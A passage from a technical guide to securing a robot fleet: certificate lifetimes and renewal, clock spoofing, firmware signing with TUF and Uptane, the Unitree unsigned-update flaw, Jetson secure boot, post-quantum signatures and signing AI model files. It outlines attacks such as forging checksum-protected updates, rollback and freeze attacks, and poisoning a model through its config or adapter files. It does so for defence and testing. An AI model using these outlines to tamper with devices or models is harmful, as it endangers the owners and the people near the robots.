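The authority can handle the renewals that one-hour certificates require. Four hundred an hour is one every nine seconds, and even if five programs on each robot have their own certificates, it handles fewer than one request a second. The difficulty is that if the authority fails, someone has to repair it within 30 minutes, even at night, or the owner has to run a second server that takes over automatically. A site with one server and nobody on call at night would do better with 24-hour certificates.

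Renewing earlier lets the fleet survive a longer outage without increasing the exposure. With 24-hour certificates and f = 0.25, the fleet survives an 18-hour outage instead of a 12-hour one, but makes 33 renewals an hour. Because (1 − f)L is always less than L, an owner who wants robots to work through a 48-hour outage has to accept that a stolen key may work for more than 48 hours.

By default, SPIRE agents renew certificates halfway through their lifetime. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference* describes an availability target setting that makes agents renew when a chosen amount of time remains instead. The target must be at least 24 hours, and the certificate lifetime must exceed it by at least 12 hours, so a 48-hour target needs a lifetime of at least 60 hours. If the lifetime is too short, the agent goes back to renewing halfway. For example, if a builder sets a 24-hour target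 but keeps SPIRE's default lifetime of one hour, the fleet is only sure to survive a 30-minute outage.

Robots also need to stagger their renewals. If all 200 start work at 6:00 with one-hour certificates, they all renew at 6:30 and again at 7:00, and the authority receives 200 requests at once. Each robot can instead renew at a random moment, for example between 0.4L and 0.6L. That spreads the requests over 12 minutes, an average of one every 3.6 seconds. But some robots then renew as late as 0.6L, so the whole fleet is sure to survive an outage of only 24 minutes.

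The same crowding can follow an outage. A SPIRE agent that fails to reach its server tries again after about 5 seconds, then waits 1.5 times longer after each failure, with 10% random variation, up to about 4 minutes. Some robots will therefore take 4 minutes to detect that the server is back, and the builder should subtract this from the longest outage the fleet can survive. After a power cut, robots may also have to prove their identity again, and by default the server limits this to one attempt per second from each network address. If all 200 robots share one address through a gateway, the last will wait at least 3 minutes and 20 seconds.

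### Missing, wrong and spoofed clocks

Expiry depends on the clock of the machine that checks the certificate. If that clock is slow by a time d, a stolen key works for L + d. If it is fast by d, the fleet survives an outage of only (1 − f)L − d. With one-hour certificates, a fleet controller whose clock is 30 minutes fast rejects robots just as they are about to renew.

A machine whose clock is slightly slow will reject a new certificate as not yet valid, so certificate authorities often set the start date a little in the past. HexDocs' *X509.Certificate.Validity* documents a software library that backdates certificates by 300 seconds for this reason. Backdating doesn't help when a clock is fast.

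A robot without a battery-backed clock loses the time whenever it loses power. It may restart with its clock set to 1970, before any of its certificates became valid. If it fetches the time over TLS, it will reject the time server's certificate too and never correct its clock. Adding a clock chip and battery at the design stage prevents this cheaply, although someone eventually has to replace the battery.

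As a stopgap, code in Chromium, Google's open-source browser project, uses the program's build date if the clock shows an earlier time. This is good enough for certificates that last years, but not for one-hour certificates. A robot whose software was built three months ago would treat a certificate issued this morning as three months in the future. Saving the time to disk every few minutes reduces the error, but a robot that was off overnight will still be hours behind.

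A better method for such robots is a signed time message. The robot sends a random number to a time server on the site, which signs the number together with the current time. The robot checks the signature with a stored public key, which it can do without knowing the date. The owner then has another long-lived key to protect and eventually replace.

Attackers can also tamper with clocks, because the usual protocol for setting them, NTP, often runs without authentication, and someone on the network can forge its responses. An attacker could move a controller's clock back so that it accepts an expired stolen certificate, or forward so that it rejects every robot. Authenticated time from several sources makes both attacks harder. Software can also limit backward changes by refusing to set the clock earlier than the latest time it has recorded. However, if an attacker then manages to move the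 clock forward, the device cannot correct it, and a technician has to reset it.

### Robots that have been offline for a long time

An inspection robot that spends eight hours in a tunnel needs certificates that last the whole trip, because its programs and any handheld controller still check them there. If the robot renews halfway through each certificate's lifetime, it may set off with only half the lifetime left, so L has to be at least 16 hours. If it always renews just before leaving, L can be 8 hours plus a margin for delays. For safety, the builder also has to decide what the robot does if its certificate expires while it is moving.

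Reconnecting is harder for a robot that has been in storage. Its one-hour certificates have expired, which doesn't matter if its device certificate is still valid. But the robot also has to verify the server, and by default a SPIRE server replaces its signing certificate within 24 hours, so a robot that has been off for two weeks has only old ones. SPIFFE's default setting then requires manual recovery. The owner can instead set up a source in advance from which the agent fetches the current certificates after a 10-minute delay. A shorter delay speeds up recovery but makes it easier for someone impersonating the server to trigger needless recoveries. The agent also has an "insecure bootstrap" option, which accepts any server and is suitable only for testing.

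Having a long-lived root authority sign the SPIRE server's certificates avoids much of this, because a robot leaving storage still has the root's certificate. But a robot that first joined with a one-time token has no lasting proof of identity, so a technician must give it a new token.

### When the authority's own certificate expires

In many systems, an intermediate authority signs the machines' certificates, and a root authority signs the intermediate's certificate. When the intermediate's certificate expires, all the certificates below it stop working at once, even recently renewed ones.

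This happened to Google's second-generation Chromecast and Chromecast Audio, which play media from a phone. Thomson (2025) reports that an intermediate certificate authority Google had created for them expired on 9 March 2025 at 16:44 UTC, after ten years. Phones then treated the devices as untrusted and refused to send them media. Cluley (2025), in *Chromecast chaos*, notes that many owners responded with a factory reset. Google advised against this because it could make recovery harder, according to CyberInsider's *Google rolls out fix for bricked Chromecast devices but there's a catch*. Google released the fix gradually, and devices had to stay online to receive it. Some owners got a device working by setting their phone's date back to before 9 March, which is also how an attacker would get an expired certificate accepted.

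The owner of a robot fleet should keep a list of every certificate in the chain, including the root, and name a person responsible for each. Robots should receive a new intermediate certificate long before the old one expires, perhaps a year ahead for one that lasts ten years. They also need a way to accept updates that doesn't depend on the expiring chain. Otherwise, if the chain expires before they are updated, someone will have to visit each of the 200 robots and update it by cable.

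Short lifetimes can cause a smaller version of this fault. If an owner raises the lifetime of SPIRE's certificates to 24 hours but leaves the signing certificate at its default of 24 hours, a robot's certificate may be set to expire after the one that signed it. SPIFFE's sample configuration leaves a wide margin, with 6-hour certificates and a 72-hour signing certificate.

### Lifetimes in use

| Certificate | Lifetime | Who chooses it |
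|---|---|---|
| SPIRE, one program | 1 hour by default | The fleet's owner |
| Let's Encrypt, short-lived | 160 hours | The website's operator, by request |
| Let's Encrypt, standard | 90 days | Let's Encrypt |
| Public website, issued from 15 March 2026 | At most 200 days | CA/Browser Forum |
| Public website, issued from 15 March 2027 | At most 100 days | CA/Browser Forum |
| Public website, issued from 15 March 2029 | At most 47 days | CA/Browser Forum |
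| ROS 2, example authority | About 10 years | The fleet's owner |

Certificates for public websites could last up to 398 days until March 2026, as Helme shows in *Shorter certificates are coming*. Twenty-five certificate authorities voted for the new timetable for shortening this limit and five abstained, while all four browser makers that voted supported it. Let's Encrypt commits to a maximum of 45 days by February 2028 in *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*. It originally chose 90 days because that was short enough to encourage automation but long enough for people to renew by hand.

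The CA/Browser Forum applies these rules only to certificates for servers that people reach through the internet, and browsers enforce them on the certificate authorities they trust. The rules cover the fleet's public web pages but not its private robots. The warehouse's robots trust only the owner's authority, which can issue certificates that last five minutes or ten years.

Public certificates would be a poor choice for the robots. A robot that connects to the fleet controller over mutual TLS needs a certificate for client authentication, and Techzine reports that Let's Encrypt planned to stop offering these from February 2026, with an extension until May for those who needed it.

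At the other extreme, the example authority certificate in ROS 2's *Understanding the security keystore* runs from June 2021 to May 2031. Ten years is normal for a root whose key is locked away, but developers may leave this key on a laptop. Anyone who copies it can create valid robot identities until 2031. Builders should also check the dates on each node's certificate and decide in advance who will replace it.

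### Issuing certificates automatically with ACME

Robotics teams often leave security off altogether because of the work of managing certificates, according to *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*. Nobody can renew 400 certificates an hour by hand, so short lifetimes require automation. SPIRE has this automation built in. Other equipment, such as gateways and charging stations, usually relies on the Automatic Certificate Management Environment (ACME), the protocol that Let's Encrypt uses.

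An ACME client opens an account with the authority and orders a certificate for a name. The authority sets a challenge for the client to prove it controls that name, for example by placing a random value on the website. The client completes the challenge, sends its new public key and receives the certificate. It orders a new certificate in the same way before each one expires.

Robots generally have no website to prove control of. Weeks, Mallaya and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Certificate Management Environment (ACME) Device Attestation Extension*, propose a challenge called device-attest-01, which uses the robot's security hardware instead:

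1. The robot orders a certificate for its serial number, or for the number of its security chip.
2. The authority sends a random token of at least 128 bits.
3. The robot combines the token with a value derived from its account key. Its security hardware produces a signed statement that covers this combination, the device's identifier and the new public key.
4. The authority checks that it trusts whoever vouches for the hardware, that the token is the one it sent, and that the identifier and public key match those in the request.
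5. The authority issues the certificate, or refuses under its own rules, for example because the statement shows an unacceptable firmware version.

The token prevents an attacker from replaying an old statement, and the account key prevents the use of a statement made for another account. Some hardware formats sign only the token, so they don't protect against the second attack. The challenge mainly proves which device is requesting the certificate and how well the device protects its key. The formats differ in how much they reveal about the device's software.

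The proposal also allows an authority to offer device-attest-01 alongside an easier challenge, so that older machines can still get certificates. Completing either challenge is enough, so an attacker will choose the easier one. Owners should therefore record which robots can pass the hardware challenge and stop offering those robots the easier one. Weeks and colleagues also recommend that the authority accept accounts only from devices the owner has already approved. They recommend that certificates for programs carry logical names, such as SPIFFE's, rather than hardware numbers, which can change in a repair.

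Builders should expect details to change, because the version of 10 August 2026 is still a draft. In June, IETF's *Review request* (2026) listed the proposal as under evaluation by the steering group that approves internet standards.

### An attacker who can still renew

Short lifetimes do little against an attacker who remains in control of the robot. Someone with root access to robot 17 can let its software renew the certificate every 30 minutes, and each new certificate will be valid. The exposure lasts at most the time the owner takes to notice plus one certificate lifetime. If an intrusion goes unnoticed for 30 days, shortening the lifetime from 24 hours to one hour reduces the maximum exposure from 31 days to just over 30.

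A thief who has only a copied key should be in a weaker position, but that depends on how the authority handles renewals. If it accepts the current certificate alone as proof, the thief can renew from anywhere. Requiring fresh proof from the robot's security chip at each renewal prevents this. The authority can also refuse to renew certificates for robots whose software has changed, if it has trustworthy evidence of what they are running.

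### Testing outages and wrong clocks

A builder can try all this in an afternoon with one-hour certificates and a few parked robots whose motors are disabled. Blocking the certificate authority at the firewall is better than switching it off, because the block is easy to undo.

| Action | What should happen | Likely fault if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Block the authority for 70 minutes | An alarm at the first failed renewal, no lapse in the first 24 to 30 minutes, and no working connections after 60 | No one monitors renewals, or open connections outlive their certificates |
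| Remove the block | Every robot renews within about 5 minutes without help | Robots retry too slowly, or a shared address slows them down |
| Set one robot's clock back two hours and offer it a controller certificate that expired an hour ago | The robot refuses it and reports the wrong time | The robot trusts its clock without checking |
| Set the same clock forward two hours | An alarm, while the other robots carry on | No one compares the robots' clocks |
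| Disconnect the robot's power and clock battery, then restart it | The robot gets the time first and then a certificate | The time server's certificate depends on the clock |
| Refuse renewal to one robot | It loses access within an hour and cannot rejoin | The operator used "evict" instead of "ban" |

The builder should also leave a robot switched off for at least two days, long enough for the server to replace its signing certificate, and then check whether the robot can rejoin without a technician.

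## Signing firmware and delivering updates

A valid certificate shows the fleet controller that it is connected to robot 17, but the robot may still be running altered firmware. Firmware here means all the software the maker ships for the robot: the code that starts the computer, the operating system and the robot's own programs.

### From the build server to a running robot

Suppose the maker releases version 12 of its firmware, a 2 GB image, for robots that run version 11. A sound procedure goes like this:

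1. The build server assembles the image and computes its SHA-256 hash.
2. The maker writes a small metadata file with the hash, size, version number and robot model. A hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that signs with private keys without releasing them, signs this file.
3. The maker publishes the image, the metadata and the signature on its update server.
4. The robot fetches the metadata first, then the image, and stops if the download exceeds the stated size.
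5. The robot verifies the signature with a public key it already holds, confirms that the version is newer and the model is right, and compares the image's hash with the signed one.
6. The robot runs from one of two system partitions, A. It writes the new image to the spare partition, B, and leaves A untouched.
7. Once the robot is parked with its motors off, it restarts from B on trial.
8. If version 12 passes its health checks, the robot confirms B as its normal partition. If not, it restarts from A and reports the failure.

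The signature in step 2 has to cover the version and model as well as the hash. Otherwise an attacker could relabel a genuine old image as version 13, or send a robot an image meant for another model. In step 6, the robot should hash what it has written to B, because a fault or an intruder may change the file between the check and the installation.

Health checks are often too weak. A check that only confirms the computer started doesn't show that the motor controllers respond or that the cameras deliver pictures. A hung system cannot roll itself back, so the robot needs a hardware timer that restarts it if the new version stops responding. A check that requires contact with the maker's cloud is too strict, because an internet outage will make healthy robots undo a good update.

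Signed firmware can still have bugs, so the owner should update two robots first, then perhaps 20, then the rest. Downloads for the whole fleet total 400 GB, but a server in the building can fetch the image once and distribute it to the robots. Nobody has to trust that server, because each robot checks the signature itself.

### Who may use the signing key

Like a TPM, an HSM protects the key from copying but not from misuse. If the build server can request signatures on its own, an intruder on that server can get malware signed. The maker should require two people to approve each release from machines other than the build server. It should also compare the HSM's log with its list of releases, since a signature that matches no release suggests misuse. Public signature logs let outsiders make a similar comparison. None of this helps if an attacker has altered the build, because the approvers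 then unknowingly approve the attacker's image.

Developers need to sign test firmware many times a day, so they should have a separate key that robots in service reject. A common mistake is to ship robots that still accept the development key, which may be stored on several laptops.

The maker also has to avoid losing the production key, since robots that accept only that key could never receive another update. Keeping a copy in a second HSM in another building protects the key against a fire. A buyer can ask for an agreement under which a third party holds a backup and releases it on stated conditions, such as the maker's bankruptcy.

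### A checksum in place of a signature: Unitree's update files

Unitree's update files were not signed. Andreas Makris, one of the researchers behind UniPwn, found the flaw, and the group Austin Hackers Anonymous (AHA!) published it in late February 2026. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) describes files in a format called UPK, which contain some package details, an encrypted payload and an MD5 checksum.

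The encryption uses TEA, a small symmetric cipher, so the same key encrypts and decrypts. The robot derives this key from a number in the package and constants built into its update program. The constants come in two versions, depending on the robot's generation. Anyone who extracts the constants can decrypt a genuine package, change it and encrypt it again, and the robot will accept it. Makris released a tool that does this.

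Encryption hides a file's contents from people without the key. It can suggest who made the file only if the maker alone has the key, but every Unitree robot needs the key to open its updates. As with Unitree's other shared keys, a stronger cipher would not help, because every robot would still have the key.

The checksum is a plain MD5 hash with no secret, so it can detect damage during a download, but an attacker who changes the payload can compute it again. MD5 is also obsolete, since researchers have long been able to create two files with the same hash, but replacing it with SHA-256 would not have fixed this vulnerability. With a digital signature, the robot holds only the public key, so an attacker who takes the robot apart learns nothing that helps to sign a file. The advisory's format description labels the MD5 value a "signature", so a buyer who asks whether updates have a signature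 should also ask which algorithm produces it and where the private key is kept.

According to AHA!, someone with special access to a robot could overwrite its whole operating system, destroy the machine or install a backdoor that survives updates. The group added that, at the time, nobody had publicly documented a way to subvert the update process and insert poisoned packages without the owner's knowledge. The flaw's severity score of 7.8 out of 10 is therefore based on local access and some action by a user. An attacker would need a second flaw to reach robots in the field unnoticed.

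According to NIST's record of the flaw, which gives the same limit, the problem appeared to affect everything Unitree offered as of 26 February 2026, although the list of confirmed products includes only Go1 and Go2 models. The group did not notify Unitree beforehand, citing the company's past hostility to such reports.

### Secure boot on a Jetson computer

The update program checks only the code delivered through it. An attacker with root access or physical access to the robot can write to its storage directly. Secure boot therefore checks the code again each time the robot starts.

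Many robots that run AI models use NVIDIA's Jetson, a family of small computers with a built-in graphics processor. On a recent model such as the Jetson Orin, secure boot builds up from the chip:

1. At power-on, the processor runs the boot ROM, a short program that the chip's manufacturer fixed in the silicon.
2. The boot ROM reads a public key from storage, computes its hash and compares it with a hash stored in fuses. These are tiny elements in the chip that the robot's maker can set once and never reset.
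3. If the hashes match, the boot ROM uses the key to verify the first bootloader, then runs it. If either check fails, the boot ROM does not run that code.
4. Each bootloader verifies the next, up to UEFI, the standard firmware that starts an operating system.
5. UEFI verifies the Linux kernel with a separate set of keys, which the maker can replace through a signed update.
6. The kernel verifies the system partition as it reads it.

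Hashing the whole 2 GB partition at every start would be slow, so step 6 commonly uses a tree of hashes. The maker divides the partition into about 490,000 blocks of 4 kB and hashes each one. It then packs every 128 hashes into a new block, hashes the new blocks, and repeats until one hash remains. The signature covers only this last hash. To read any block, the kernel checks the block and at most three levels of hashes above it.

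NVIDIA ships Jetson modules without the robot maker's key in their fuses, and in that state the modules start unsigned code. The robot's maker has to set the fuses and then separately enable the checks in steps 5 and 6. A maker that stops after step 4 can truthfully advertise secure boot even though the robot will run any kernel an intruder installs, so buyers should ask which of these checks are on.

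Faults in the boot ROM are the most serious because updates cannot fix them. In 2018 the security researcher Kate Temkin disclosed one in the Tegra X1, the processor in the older Jetson TX1 and the Nintendo Switch. In USB recovery mode, the boot ROM copied more data than its memory buffer could hold. An attacker with a USB cable could use this to run their own code before any signature check. NVIDIA corrected later chips but could not repair those already sold. Because the attack requires physical access, it is a greater risk for a robot that delivers parcels than for one in a locked warehouse.

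Secure boot also leaves no evidence that another machine can check, which is the purpose of measured boot.

### What a valid signature leaves open

Suppose version 9 had a flaw that gave attackers root access, and version 10 fixed it. The signature on version 9 is still valid, so an attacker who can answer the robot's update requests may offer it version 9 again and then use the flaw. This is a replay, or rollback, attack. The robot can refuse any version lower than its own, but if it records that version in an ordinary file, an intruder with root access can edit the file. The minimum acceptable version should therefore be stored in hardware, such as a TPM counter or fuses.

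A row of 32 fuses allows 32 increases to the minimum version, and a maker who sets one fuse each quarter will use them up in eight years. It is better to raise the minimum only for releases that fix a serious flaw. The robot should do so only after it has confirmed that the new version works. If it raises the minimum before the trial and version 12 then fails, secure boot will reject version 11 as well, and the robot won't start.

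An attacker can also keep a robot on an old release by answering every update request with outdated metadata that carries a valid signature. The robot then accepts the metadata as current. Checking version numbers doesn't detect this freeze attack, because the metadata is never older than what the robot already has.

An attacker can disrupt a robot with several computers by mixing firmware versions. The main computer and twelve motor controllers may each have their own image, all validly signed. An attacker who delivers the new image to the main computer but withholds the controllers' updates creates a combination that nobody has tested. If the new version changed the units for torque requests, the old controllers will misread every request.

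The worst case is theft of the signing key. If one key signs everything, the thief can sign any image. If the robots accept a replacement key only in a message signed with the old one, the thief can send that message first and lock out the maker.

### How The Update Framework divides the authority to sign

The Update Framework (TUF) is an open specification for update systems that can survive the theft of some of their keys. It divides signing among four roles, each with its own keys. The expiry periods in this table are examples for the warehouse's robots.

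| Role | What it signs | Where its keys are | Expires after | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys of every role and how many must sign | Offline, in separate safes | 1 year | Replaces stolen keys |
| Targets | The hash and size of each image | Offline HSM | 3 months | Excludes altered images |
| Snapshot | The current version of every targets file | Online or offline | 1 week | Prevents mixing |
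| Timestamp | The version of the latest snapshot | Online, on the update server | 1 day | Exposes freezing |

A robot checking for updates first fetches any new root files. It then reads the timestamp file, the snapshot file listed in the timestamp, the targets file listed in the snapshot, and finally the image. At each stage it checks the signatures and the expiry date, and rejects any metadata version lower than the last one it accepted.

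With a timestamp that expires after one day, an attacker can hide a new release for at most a day before the robot notices that its information is out of date. The robot should then stop installing updates and raise an alarm, but keep running its current firmware. As with certificates, an attacker who sets the robot's clock back gains that much extra time.

The timestamp needs a new signature every day, so its key is kept on an online server and is the easiest to steal. A thief with only this key can make old information look current but cannot add an image. The thief could also sign a timestamp with an enormous version number, so that robots would reject the maker's genuine timestamps as too old. To recover from this, TUF has robots discard their stored timestamp and snapshot files when the root role replaces either key, and version counting starts again.

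These counters apply to the metadata, not directly to the firmware. If the newest targets file still lists version 9 alongside version 12, a robot that doesn't compare firmware versions may install version 9 even though every TUF check passes. Makers should remove unsafe releases from that file and have the robot enforce its own minimum firmware version.

### When a thief has one of three root keys

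Suppose the maker has three root keys, A, B and C, and robots require signatures from any two. The robots hold version 7 of the root file, which states these rules. A thief steals key A and uses it to sign a version 8 that names the thief's own keys. The robots reject the file because it has only one valid signature.

After discovering the theft, the maker creates key D and writes its own version 8 of the root file, which lists B, C and D and still requires two signatures. A new root file needs enough signatures under both the old rules and the new ones. B and C appear in both lists, so signatures from those two keys are enough. Each robot that accepts the maker's version 8 ignores key A from then on.

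A robot that was in storage still has version 7 of the root file and still trusts key A. If the thief who took A later steals B as well, the two keys can sign a false version 8 that this robot will accept. The maker should therefore update every robot quickly, and the root file's yearly expiry limits how long the old rules remain in use. Robots that have missed several versions have to fetch them in order, because they check version 9 against the keys in version 8, so the maker must keep all the old root files available.

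The benefit of a threshold can be estimated. If a thief has a probability p of obtaining each key in a given year, independently of the others, the probability of obtaining at least two out of three is

3p²(1 − p) + p³

If a maker has three signing keys and needs any two to sign firmware, and each key independently has a 1% chance of being stolen, the chance that a thief gets enough keys to sign is about 0.03%, compared with 1% for a single key. If each key also has a 1% chance of being lost, the maker has the same 0.03% chance of losing at least two and being unable to sign. Requiring all three signatures would cut the theft risk to one in a million, but losing any one key would then stop the maker from signing, and that risk is about 3%. The calculation fails if all three keys are in one building or if one administrator can use them all, because they are then likely to be stolen or lost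 together.

### Uptane: separate checks for what exists and what to install

Uptane adapts TUF to vehicles, which, like robots, have many small computers of different ages. It uses two repositories. The image repository lists every genuine image and keeps its most important keys offline. The director repository has online keys and selects which of those images each vehicle should install.

Each motor controller on robot 17 would send the main computer a signed report of the software it is running, and the main computer would forward these reports to the director. The director would choose images that work together and sign a list of them for robot 17 alone. The main computer would accept an image only if the director's list and the image repository gave the same hash and size for it.

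An attacker who takes over the director can choose which genuine images are installed, including unsuitable ones, but cannot add malware that passes the full check. An attacker with the image repository's signing keys still needs the director to order the installation. Some small controllers lack the memory or speed for the full check, so Uptane allows them to check only the director's signature. An intruder who has the director's key and controls the main computer can then install anything on them. A controller that can move an arm with dangerous force should therefore do the full check, even if it needs a better chip.

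The split could also suit the division between maker and owner, with the maker running the image repository and the owner running a director inside the warehouse. Updates would then wait for the owner's maintenance window, and nobody at the maker could change 200 robots overnight. But the owner would have another critical server to protect.

### Choosing a signature algorithm for machines that last 10 to 20 years

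A robot bought in 2027 and kept for 15 years will still be checking signatures in 2042. Most firmware signatures today use RSA or ECDSA, an elliptic-curve method. With either method, a large enough quantum computer could derive the private key from the public key. Post-quantum algorithms rely on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently with a quantum computer.

On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) announced in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. The agencies assessed that recent advances in AI "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography, but they urged industry and government to upgrade quickly.

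The agencies did not name the affected algorithms. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from NSA's accompanying guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers thought. These include P-256, which is very commonly used for ECDSA, and the curve used in Ed25519 signatures. He notes that the guidance tells organisations to look for these curves but doesn't flag RSA or the larger curve P-384. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that the guidance does not describe any of the listed algorithms as broken or weakened, and that none was approved for national security systems anyway. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier had heard from a reliable source that P-256 was broken in the technical sense, which does not necessarily mean that a practical attack exists.

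Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed on 5 December that each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) relays an Axios report that the labs have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. This gives a maker choosing a key for a robot with a 15-year service life enough reason to avoid 256-bit curves, even though nobody has published an attack.

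A June 2026 executive order requires post-quantum key exchange by 2030 and post-quantum signatures by 2031 on federal high-value assets and high-impact systems, according to Matishak and Martin. They give 2035 as the deadline for the whole federal migration, while Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, gives 2030. EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) supports the later date. These dates may move, because NIST (2026) called on 3 December for a much faster transition and, as Soghoian reports, plans a more aggressive timetable. The deadlines do not bind a private warehouse, but they will influence what suppliers sell.

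Signatures can move to post-quantum algorithms slightly later than encryption. An attacker can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them in 2035, but a forged update is useful only if a robot still accepts that type of signature when the attacker becomes able to forge it. Valsorda notes that authentication is secure only once no vulnerable trust anchors remain, so adding a post-quantum key to a robot achieves little while the robot still accepts updates signed with P-256 alone.

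The main options differ greatly in size:

| Algorithm | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | Mathematical basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA with P-256 | 64 | 64 | Elliptic curves |
| ECDSA with P-384 | 96 | 96 | Elliptic curves |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 | 3,309 | Lattices |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 | Lattices |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 | 7,856 | Hash functions |
| LMS, up to 32,768 signatures | 56 | 1,612 | Hash functions |

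Even the largest of these signatures is negligible beside a 2 GB image, but a motor controller with a few kilobytes of free memory may have to process the signature in pieces.

ML-DSA is NIST's general-purpose post-quantum signature standard, and a maker can use it much like ECDSA. Its security depends on structured lattices. Anthropic's models also examined these lattices, and on 30 November 2026 the company published a theoretical attack on their mathematics. Outside cryptographers judged that the attack does not threaten systems in use, and NIST remains confident in its standards, but Otto quotes Anthropic as "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run.

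Hash-based signatures need only a secure hash function, which the robot already relies on to check its files, so they are the most cautious choice for a key that has to last 20 years. SLH-DSA signs slowly, but a maker who releases firmware once a month will hardly notice. LMS signatures are smaller, but each one uses up a one-time key, and if the maker uses the same one-time key twice, an attacker may be able to forge a signature. Restoring an HSM from an old backup can cause this reuse. The number of one-time keys is also fixed in advance. With ten signed files a month, a smaller LMS key that allows 1,024 signatures would run out after about eight and a half years.

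### Why the key in the chip is hardest to change

Once the software supports a new algorithm, the owner can move one-hour certificates to it within a day. A signed update can also change the update program's keys, but not secure boot's root key, because the robot's maker has permanently set that key's hash in fuses. In its 2 December release, reprinted by Design & Reuse as *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography to Protect National Security Systems*, the NSA warns that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase and could require costly hardware replacement.

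The boot ROM contains the code that verifies signatures, so if that code handles only RSA and elliptic curves, no later update can add support for ML-DSA. Storing a larger key is not a problem, because the fuses hold a 32-byte hash whether the key has 64 bytes or 2,592. Some chips, including the Jetson Orin, have room for several key hashes, so the maker can retire a stolen key and switch to a spare, but the spare must still use an algorithm that the boot ROM supports.

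An attacker who learned to derive a P-256 private key from its public key could take the public key from any copy of the firmware and sign a bootloader for every robot with that key in its fuses. The attacker would still have to write the bootloader to each robot's storage. A maker can prevent the attacker from doing this through a network update by having the update program require two signatures on each image, one conventional and one post-quantum. An intruder who already has root access, or physical access to the storage, can still bypass the update program.

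The best choice for a new robot is a processor whose boot ROM can verify a post-quantum signature. According to Otto, new equipment for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, which should increase the supply of such processors. If none is available, NSA's guidance, as quoted by Valsorda, allows 3,072-bit RSA or P-384 as the minimum for root keys during the transition. Owners of existing robots should ask the maker which algorithm and key size the fuses lock in, and record the answer in the fleet register.

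### Offering the robot an old image and an altered one

The tester needs a spare robot with disabled motors, a way to restore it, and a genuine test release from the maker. In this example, the robot runs version 12, which raised the hardware minimum to 12, and the test release is version 13. The tester installs the genuine update last so the robot stays on version 12 for the other tests.

| What the tester does | What should happen | Likely fault if it doesn't |
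|---|---|---|
| Offer version 11 with its original, valid signature | The robot refuses it and records the reason | The robot checks the signature but not the version |
| Offer version 13 with one byte changed | The robot refuses it before restarting | The robot doesn't check the image's hash |
| Change the byte again and recompute every hash and checksum, leaving the old signature | The robot refuses it | The robot relies on a checksum, as Unitree's did |
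| Offer version 13 with expired metadata | The robot refuses it and raises an alarm | The robot ignores expiry dates or has the wrong time |
| Write an altered bootloader directly to the spare partition and select it | The robot refuses to run it | Nobody set the fuses |
| Write version 11 directly to the spare partition and select it | The robot refuses to run it | The minimum version is in an ordinary file |
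| Offer the genuine version 13 | The robot installs it, restarts and confirms it | The update program is broken, so the earlier refusals prove nothing |

The two tests that write directly to storage are the most likely to leave the robot unable to start, so the tester should first confirm that the maker's signed recovery image works on that robot.

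## Signing AI models

A firmware signature covers a robot's control model only if the model is part of the firmware image. Many makers deliver the model separately, because models change more often than firmware and may come from a different company. Hashes and signatures work the same way for models and firmware, but a model has more pieces, and more people alter it before it reaches the robot.

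### Files that change behaviour without touching the weights

The warehouse's control model has 14 GB of weights, usually split into several files. The small files stored with them can affect the robot just as much. A tokenizer converts written instructions into numbers the model can process. A configuration file describes how to assemble the model and may also determine how its outputs become movements. Many control models produce values between −1 and 1, which the robot's software multiplies by a scale from this file. Changing one character could, for example, raise the scale for driving speed from 0.5 to 9.5 metres a second without changing the hashes of the weights.

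Signing only the weights is not enough. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the templates and settings around a model, which developers often edit after signing the weights. Signing the whole release and checking all of it before use stops the attack.

Developers also fine-tune models, which means training them further for a particular job. They often leave the original weights alone and put the changes in a separate file called an adapter. In a common method, the software replaces a weight matrix W with

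W′ = W + BA

where B and A are two much thinner matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. With 16 columns in B and 16 rows in A, the two together hold about 131,000. Adapting two such matrices in each of a model's 32 layers takes 8.4 million numbers, or 17 MB at 16 bits each. Someone who can replace this 17 MB file can change the behaviour of the whole 14 GB model.

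Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that if a developer signs each file separately, people could mix signed files that don't belong together. A robot might load an adapter trained for last year's weights even though every file has a valid signature. Signing everything as one large package prevents this, but then changing one setting means signing and distributing the entire package again. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) adds that some systems combine models, adapters and prompt templates while running, so the final combination may never exist as a file to sign. A robot's owner can limit this problem by approving a short list of combinations in advance.

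### How the OpenSSF Model Signing format works

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has published a format that signs a list of files instead of one large package. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe it as suitable for models of any type and size. Signing a model directory works like this:

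1. The signing tool computes a hash of every file, normally with SHA-256.
2. It lists each file's path and hash in a manifest.
3. It puts the manifest in a signed statement. The statement uses a standard layout from in-toto, an open framework for signed claims about software.
4. It wraps the statement and the signature together in an envelope, and adds the public key, certificate or other material needed to check them.
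5. It saves the result as a separate file, usually called model.sig, beside the model. The model's own files stay as they were.

Without the surrounding structure, and with shortened hashes, the manifest for the warehouse's model might look like this:

```
weights-1.safetensors   sha256   9b1f4c...
weights-2.safetensors   sha256   e07a52...
adapter.safetensors     sha256   41d8c3...
config.json             sha256   c65e90...
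tokenizer.json          sha256   08fb27...
```
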